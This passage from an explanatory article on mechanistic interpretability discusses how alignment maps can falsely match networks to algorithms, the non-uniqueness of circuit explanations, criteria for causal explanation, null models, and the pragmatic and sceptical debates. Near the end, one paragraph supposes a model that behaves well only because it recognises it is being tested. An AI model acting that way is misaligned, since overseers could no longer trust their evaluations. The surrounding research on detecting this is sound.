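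The most flexible map also reached more than 80 per cent on a network with random weights. This network could not do the task, so it did not satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

A second experiment used Pythia language models and indirect-object identification, the task with two names described earlier. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names, including the answer, appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also matched it, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, even though those models had never learned the task.

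A further experiment is more worrying because it suggests that non-linear maps can't reliably show which of two algorithms a capable network uses. The expressions "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always have the same value but different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to represent the steps of the first expression in its second layer, and trained another on the steps of the second expression. With rotations, the first network matched the correct algorithm perfectly at that layer and the wrong one about 75 per cent of the time. The second network matched the correct algorithm perfectly and the wrong one about 65 per cent of the time. With non-linear maps, nearly all of the difference disappeared for both networks.

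The flexible maps sometimes failed. One proposed algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into a variable, and every type of map scored about 50 per cent on it. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the non-linear map exceeded 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55 per cent. The map was probably too small to store the lookup table that the proof describes. Poor training can also cause a poor score. In one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the search found no good match even though the model could do the task.

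### Generalisation and the case for linear maps

A lookup table should fail on entries it has never seen, so one defence is to test the map on new material. The original test of the Pythia models used new sentences, but with names the map had already seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on different names, even their most complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still matched the algorithm perfectly, and linear maps did reasonably well. This suggests that the trained model represents the order of the names independently of which names are used.

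Generalisation is therefore a useful test, but it is not enough to show which algorithm a network uses. In the experiments with "and" and "or", every test input was new, and the non-linear maps still matched both algorithms. The maps generalised without distinguishing the steps the network was trained to use from the alternative. The test with new names separated a model that could do the task from one that could not, which is easier to check from the models' answers.

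The other defence is to allow only linear maps. On the name task, the 410-million-parameter model began to improve at around training step 3,000. A complex map scored almost perfectly before, during and after this change, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that, at the time of writing, nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, although it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form.

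Sutter and colleagues find the case for linear maps intuitive but admit that they can't justify it formally. The difficulty is partly circular, because we need to know how the network encodes information to decide which maps to allow, but we are using the maps to find that out. We may miss a variable that the network uses if we allow only linear maps, and find variables that it doesn't use if we allow any map. This is the non-linear representation dilemma, which closely resembles the older dispute about complex probes. Accuracy doesn't resolve it, because a more flexible map will usually score higher and there is no agreed penalty for flexibility. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

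### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

In November 2026, several of the same researchers showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) that a linear map can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. They began with a deliberately absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent English model should follow this rule, since "The woman" takes "is".

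Suppose an activation has two entries, (g, n), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and n is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Only n affects the verb, and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is d = 2n. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman" gives (1, −1), so d is −2 for both.

An alignment map can rewrite each activation as (g, n − g), so "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "The woman" becomes (1, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of "The man" with that of "The woman" gives (1, 0), and reversing the map gives g = 1 and n = 1. Then d is 2, and the model prefers "are". The swap makes a feminine subject appear to cause a plural verb because reversing the map adds the first coordinate to the second to recover n.

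The edited activation (1, 1) is also exactly what "The women" would produce, so checking whether the activation is natural would not reveal the problem. Both directions can be active on normal text, unlike in the subspace patching illusion described earlier, where the patch used a direction that was inactive on such text.

Patching along one direction can't reverse the verb in this example, because it can raise n by at most 1, which leaves d at 0. The linear map succeeds because it can stretch the activation as well as rotate it. *Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. It also proves a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

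By adding a small linear step in two dimensions to the usual rotation, the team found a map that made the absurd rule appear to work in Pythia-1B. The same method gave a more plausible but equally misleading result for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. With the new map, the team appeared to find the "carry the one" variable that they had missed with rotations, and swapping its value changed the answer from 91 to 81, as it would in the algorithm.

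Other evidence suggests that the model does not use this supposed variable:

- Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average.
- Maps of the same kind could use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10.
- Problems with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

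The ablation result is weaker evidence than it seems, because other components may have compensated. The comparison of directions is more informative, since it shows whether the differences between ordinary inputs already point towards the change in output. But the paper doesn't define exactly when two directions are causally unrelated. We can rely on grammar to judge this for gender and verb number in English, but we may not know which connections are absurd for an unfamiliar behaviour.

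### Several explanations for one network

Even when the map is not misleading, more than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is True when exactly one of two inputs is True.

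They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. The same neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if we count both 1 and 2 as True, and "and" if we count only 2 as True. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

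Starting from algorithms gave a similar result. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Across their experiments, fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one such alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

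| Neurons per hidden layer | Median circuit interpretations | Median perfect alignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree, because an algorithm is counted again each time it fits a different group of neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer explanations for each one than their size would suggest, but nobody can count them. A network somewhat larger than the logic-gate networks, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

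Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept any explanation that works. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds in the dispute over subspace patching. The defence is weaker if we want to know what the network will do in untested situations, because explanations that fit the tested swaps equally well may predict different behaviour there.

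Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, since several can be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different account. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria instead of one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignments are not unique and compares circuits through the representations they share. But *Parasite Features* argues that even a unique alignment could be wrong, because the only map that passes the test might join two unrelated directions.

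## What evidence would count as a causal explanation

When several accounts of a network pass the same tests, researchers need a way to decide whether any of them explains the behaviour. Asking for causes is not enough because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, we already know the low-level causal facts in one sense. Each number in a network is calculated from earlier numbers by a known formula. The difficulty is choosing which of these facts to report and showing that the resulting summary is right.

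### Causes as handles

Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward helped develop, is the least demanding standard. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided that the intervention affects Y only through X. The account grew out of theories that treat causes as handles for manipulating effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) puts it.

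In the earlier example of an activation with two equal entries, a and b, setting a to its singular value changes the verb but setting b to its singular value does not, so only a is a cause. The superposition example shows why an intervention on X must affect Y only through X. Adding the legal-text vector changed the verb only because it also lowered the reading for plural subjects, so it was not an intervention on the legal-text feature alone.

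Switching off a component may have no effect if another component can do the same job. For example, if either head A or head B is enough to produce "are", switching off only one of them doesn't change the verb. Under Woodward's definition, A is still a cause, because the experimenter can hold other variables fixed, and changing A changes the verb when B is kept off.

This standard is too permissive. Zeroing the component that detects that a verb should come next, or disabling the step that rescales the residual stream, would probably change the logit difference between "are" and "is". Both are causes of the output, but neither explains why the model produced the plural. Patching between "The parents" and "The parent" excludes such causes.

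### Parts and their organisation

A mechanistic explanation has to show the parts of a system, what each one does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that studying a network piece by piece does not reveal how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding.

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. According to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, it does if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. For subject-verb agreement, switching the prompt from a plural to a singular subject should change the vector, and changing the vector should change the verb. Entry b fails this test because changing it does not change the verb.

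However, the misleading direction from the subspace patching illusion passes Craver's test. In that example, one entry tracked grammatical number without affecting anything, and the other could affect the verb but was always 0. The projection onto the diagonal between them is 0.71 for plural prompts and −0.71 for singular ones, and patching along the diagonal reverses the verb. Both halves of the test therefore succeed, although the model never uses the diagonal to choose a verb.

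A later version of the idea handles this better. Critics had objected that nobody can change a part without also changing the whole that contains it. In reply, *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, which Craver co-wrote, argues that a relevant part is one that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. By that test, the diagonal isn't a relevant part. Copying the whole activation from a singular prompt leaves the verb plural, so the subject doesn't normally affect the verb through the diagonal.

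### Four conditions for an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation that combine causes, parts and testability. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | Meaning | A claim that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, not the software around it. | "The chatbot wrote 'is' because the random draw picked an unlikely word." |
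| Ontic | It refers to things that exist in the model, not to convenient fictions. | "The model behaves as if it were consulting a grammar book." |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output. | "A probe on layer 8 predicts the verb." |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that a test could contradict. | "Something in the network influences the verb somehow." |

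The causal-mechanistic condition is by far the hardest to meet, because it allows no unexplained gaps. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" would fail it, since it did not identify the components that turn "spider" into "8". The circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement would fail too, because it leaves out the attention heads. The condition is therefore more useful for locating the gaps in an account than for rejecting every account that has one.

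The model-level condition also limits what an explanation covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that people interact with AI systems, which may sample text, use tools or run several models together, and that an account of one network may not explain what such a system does.

They also call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, match the model's layer by layer. They argue that each model has a single ideal explanation of this kind. Even if they are right, researchers still need evidence that identifies it. Such evidence can be hard to find, as the tiny XOR network with 45,543 consistent interpretations shows.

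### What an experiment measures and what it leaves open

Joshi and colleagues distinguish an estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, from an estimator, a procedure for approximating it. A probe's accuracy estimates how well an activation predicts a property, while patching estimates how much an edit changes the output on average. A more accurate estimate of the probe's performance therefore won't answer a question about the effect of an edit.

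An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. An estimand is identifiable up to such a class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and a different value for other classes. The activation with two equal entries provides a small example. Suppose a researcher does not know which entry determines the logit difference d, and considers three hypotheses:

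| Hypothesis | d on a plural prompt | d after setting b to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 2a | 2 | 2 |
| d = 2b | 2 | −2 |
| d = a + b | 2 | 0 |

Recordings alone cannot distinguish the three hypotheses, which therefore form one equivalence class. Setting b to −1 gives a different result under each hypothesis, so this single intervention is enough to tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

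Some purposes require finer distinctions between hypotheses than others. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering may need only the right subspace, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual elements within that subspace. They also warn that proving a method recovers unique features does not show that the model computes with those features, so an intervention is still needed.

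### How far claims go beyond the evidence

In the audit of 186 claims from 50 papers described earlier, Joshi and colleagues placed the method and wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder. Of the 185 claims whose method they could grade, 99 (53.5 per cent) had wording on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 76 claims, typically when a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". It was two rungs for the other 23, for example when a paper concluded from a probe that a model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

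The figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original grading with human oversight. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, repeated the grading from fixed instructions, the share of claims with gaps ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The audit also graded hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged. Treating phrases like "the circuit" as mere names would lower the original figure to 47 per cent.

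The paper also classifies the verb "encodes" inconsistently. Its grading rules place the verb on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A researcher who followed the checklist could therefore have failed the audit. This inconsistency supports the paper's claim that the field lacks settled terms, but it also makes the audit a poor measure of how many papers overclaim.

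### Dead salmon and null models

The brain-imaging study mentioned earlier found apparent responses in a dead salmon because it tested many brain locations without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 locations and a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about 500 positive results.

For interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in untrained networks, Méloux and colleagues recommend comparison with a null model, a version of the system that keeps its architecture but lacks the mechanism in question. One runs the same analysis on B null models and calculates

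p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models scores as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The third task was to predict the location of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Its null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than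 the random ones.

Comparing a probe's performance on a trained model and a random one tests whether training added anything to what the words already provide, not whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe for whether "parents" is singular or plural might do no better on the trained model than on the random one, because the noun's embedding is enough to determine this, but the trained model's later layers could still use that information to determine the verb's form.

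Researchers can use other null models to address other doubts. For example, they can randomise a single block to see whether it matters. Many of these checks need little compute and no retraining, so model size is a weak reason to omit them.

Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much a result varies with the data, the random seed and analysis choices. When several explanations fit equally well, measuring this variation cannot show which is correct, so Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of only the one the method happened to return.

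### Testing the claim that a vector carries number

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain vector at the subject's position carries the subject's number. Each of the following tests would add something to the case:

| Test | Result that would support the claim | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on new data | The vector predicts number in unfamiliar sentences. | The information is present. |
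| Ablation | Removing the vector makes the verb less accurate. | The model depends on the vector. |
| Patching | Swapping in the plural value makes a singular subject take "are". | The vector's value affects which verb the model prefers. |
| Specificity | The swap leaves the verb's tense and other tasks unchanged. | The edit does not simply disrupt the model. |
| Transfer | The swap also works with other verbs and sentence structures. | The result does not depend on one template. |
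| Rival accounts | Other explanations predict results that do not occur. | The evidence favours this account over those. |
| Forecasts | Researchers correctly predict the result of an untried intervention. | The account covers more than the results it was built to fit. |

The first three tests match information, use and misrepresentation, three criteria for a representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Misrepresentation means that it must be possible for the vector to be wrong. If the vector has the plural value for a singular subject, the model should treat the subject as plural.

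The earlier cautions about backup components and misleading patches apply to the ablation and patching tests. To test specificity, a researcher could swap the vector in past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects. If the swap changed the verb there, it would be altering more than grammatical number.

Transfer to sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" is a demanding test of whether a vector carries the subject's number. Changing the number at "athlete" should change the verb that comes after "like". If changing it at "managers" also changed that verb, the vector would carry the number of any nearby noun rather than the subject's in particular.

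Even a vector that passes all these tests might do something simpler than carry the subject's number, such as promote plural verbs. The sentence "The parents hurt" can help distinguish the two, because "hurt" has the same past-tense form for singular and plural subjects, and the next word could be "themselves". Giving the vector its singular value should make "themselves" less likely if the vector carries number, but not if it only promotes plural verbs. Finding no effect would be less informative, because the model might get the number for "themselves" from another copy of that information.

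Méloux and colleagues prove that simplicity cannot always decide between rival explanations. They use a model like the earlier one, in which either of two components, A and B, is enough. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no general preference for simplicity can choose between a circuit with only A and one with only B. Interventions can show that both circuits are incomplete explanations. When a researcher forces A on, the full model always gives a positive output, but the circuit with only B still gives a negative output whenever the input is negative. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. More tests of this kind can rule out explanations but never add new ones, as long as at least one explanation fits perfectly.

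In larger networks, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will separate the rivals. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, cites two published analyses of the same small network that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. The paper suggests several properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of them is being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would raise

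log P(data | explanation) − complexity

For example, someone might try to fix a failed account of agreement by adding "except when the subject is 'scissors'". If this turns one 50/50 prediction into a certain and correct one, the first term rises by 1 bit. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, the total falls by 19 bits, so the exception is not worth adding. However, different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently.

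Forecasts protect best against this kind of patching up, because nobody can add an exception for a result they haven't seen. The prediction about colour codes in the study of the two "green" latents was one such forecast. Forecasts are also more informative when they are precise. It is easy to predict correctly that an edit will change the logit difference, since most large edits do. A prediction that it will fall from 4 to about −2, and that the same edit at another noun will leave it near 4, would be hard to get right by luck.

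### The pragmatic view

Few accounts of large models would pass all seven tests, and some researchers doubt that one that does is worth waiting for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers critical to making advanced AI safe. The team tracks its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and developing new ones only when those fail.

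The best argument for this approach is that it exposes mistakes quickly. People can believe a convincing but wrong explanation of a model's internals for years if nothing depends on it. The comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simple probes and prompts support this point. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude knows it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

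Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, which requires ruling out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. Pragmatists therefore face the same identifiability problem as everyone else. Méloux and colleagues, who share much of the pragmatic outlook, add that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious "dead salmon" results if it lacks a null model and a measure of uncertainty.

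These replies are strongest when developers cannot test a model under the conditions that matter. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, operators cannot keep checking it against new examples, as they can with a filter for malicious prompts. But a mechanistic account is no safer there if all its evidence comes from the same tests. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes scoring every method by how well it predicts behaviour under increasingly unfamiliar conditions. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B, a probe on the model's internal activations fell to chance on unfamiliar data, with an error score of 0.501 (0 is perfect), while predictions from the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104.

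### The sceptical view

A more radical objection is that the explanation researchers want may not exist. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, whether or not a person could summarise how it makes them. A network might depend on very many small, interacting regularities, and any account short enough to read would then leave out many of them, including some that decide unusual cases. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of work have produced no insight into AI behaviour because the research rests on a flawed assumption.

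*The limited upside of interpretability* extends the argument to advanced AI agents. It suggests that their interactions with their environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict the result faster than running the process. If so, even a perfect description of the network would be little help in predicting what the agent will do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field depends on an unproven assumption, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems such as language models. This could be false if models rely on "alien concepts", which matter to their behaviour but which no human could understand. They argue that a network that generalises must contain regularities, so there should be a description of it that is shorter than a list of its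 answers. But that description could still be far too long for a person to follow. For example, the circuit for choosing between two verb forms in Llama 3.1 8B had about 100,000 connections.

A system that is unpredictable in detail can still have simple regularities. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its pressure depends on its temperature in a simple way. *The limited upside of interpretability* itself concedes that coarse models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions. In each of six language models, flipping a single axis for grammatical number reversed the preferred verb, without a description of the rest of the network. The "spider" experiments of 2026 also make it hard to maintain that interpretability has given no insight into behaviour.

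Researchers can therefore test the sceptical view one behaviour at a time. Méloux and colleagues define residual risk as the error left by the best explanation of a permitted kind, such as a circuit with at most 50 components. If this error stays large however long researchers search, and falls only when the explanation becomes too long to follow, the sceptics are probably right about that behaviour. A small error would be evidence against them, but only for the prompts and interventions tested.
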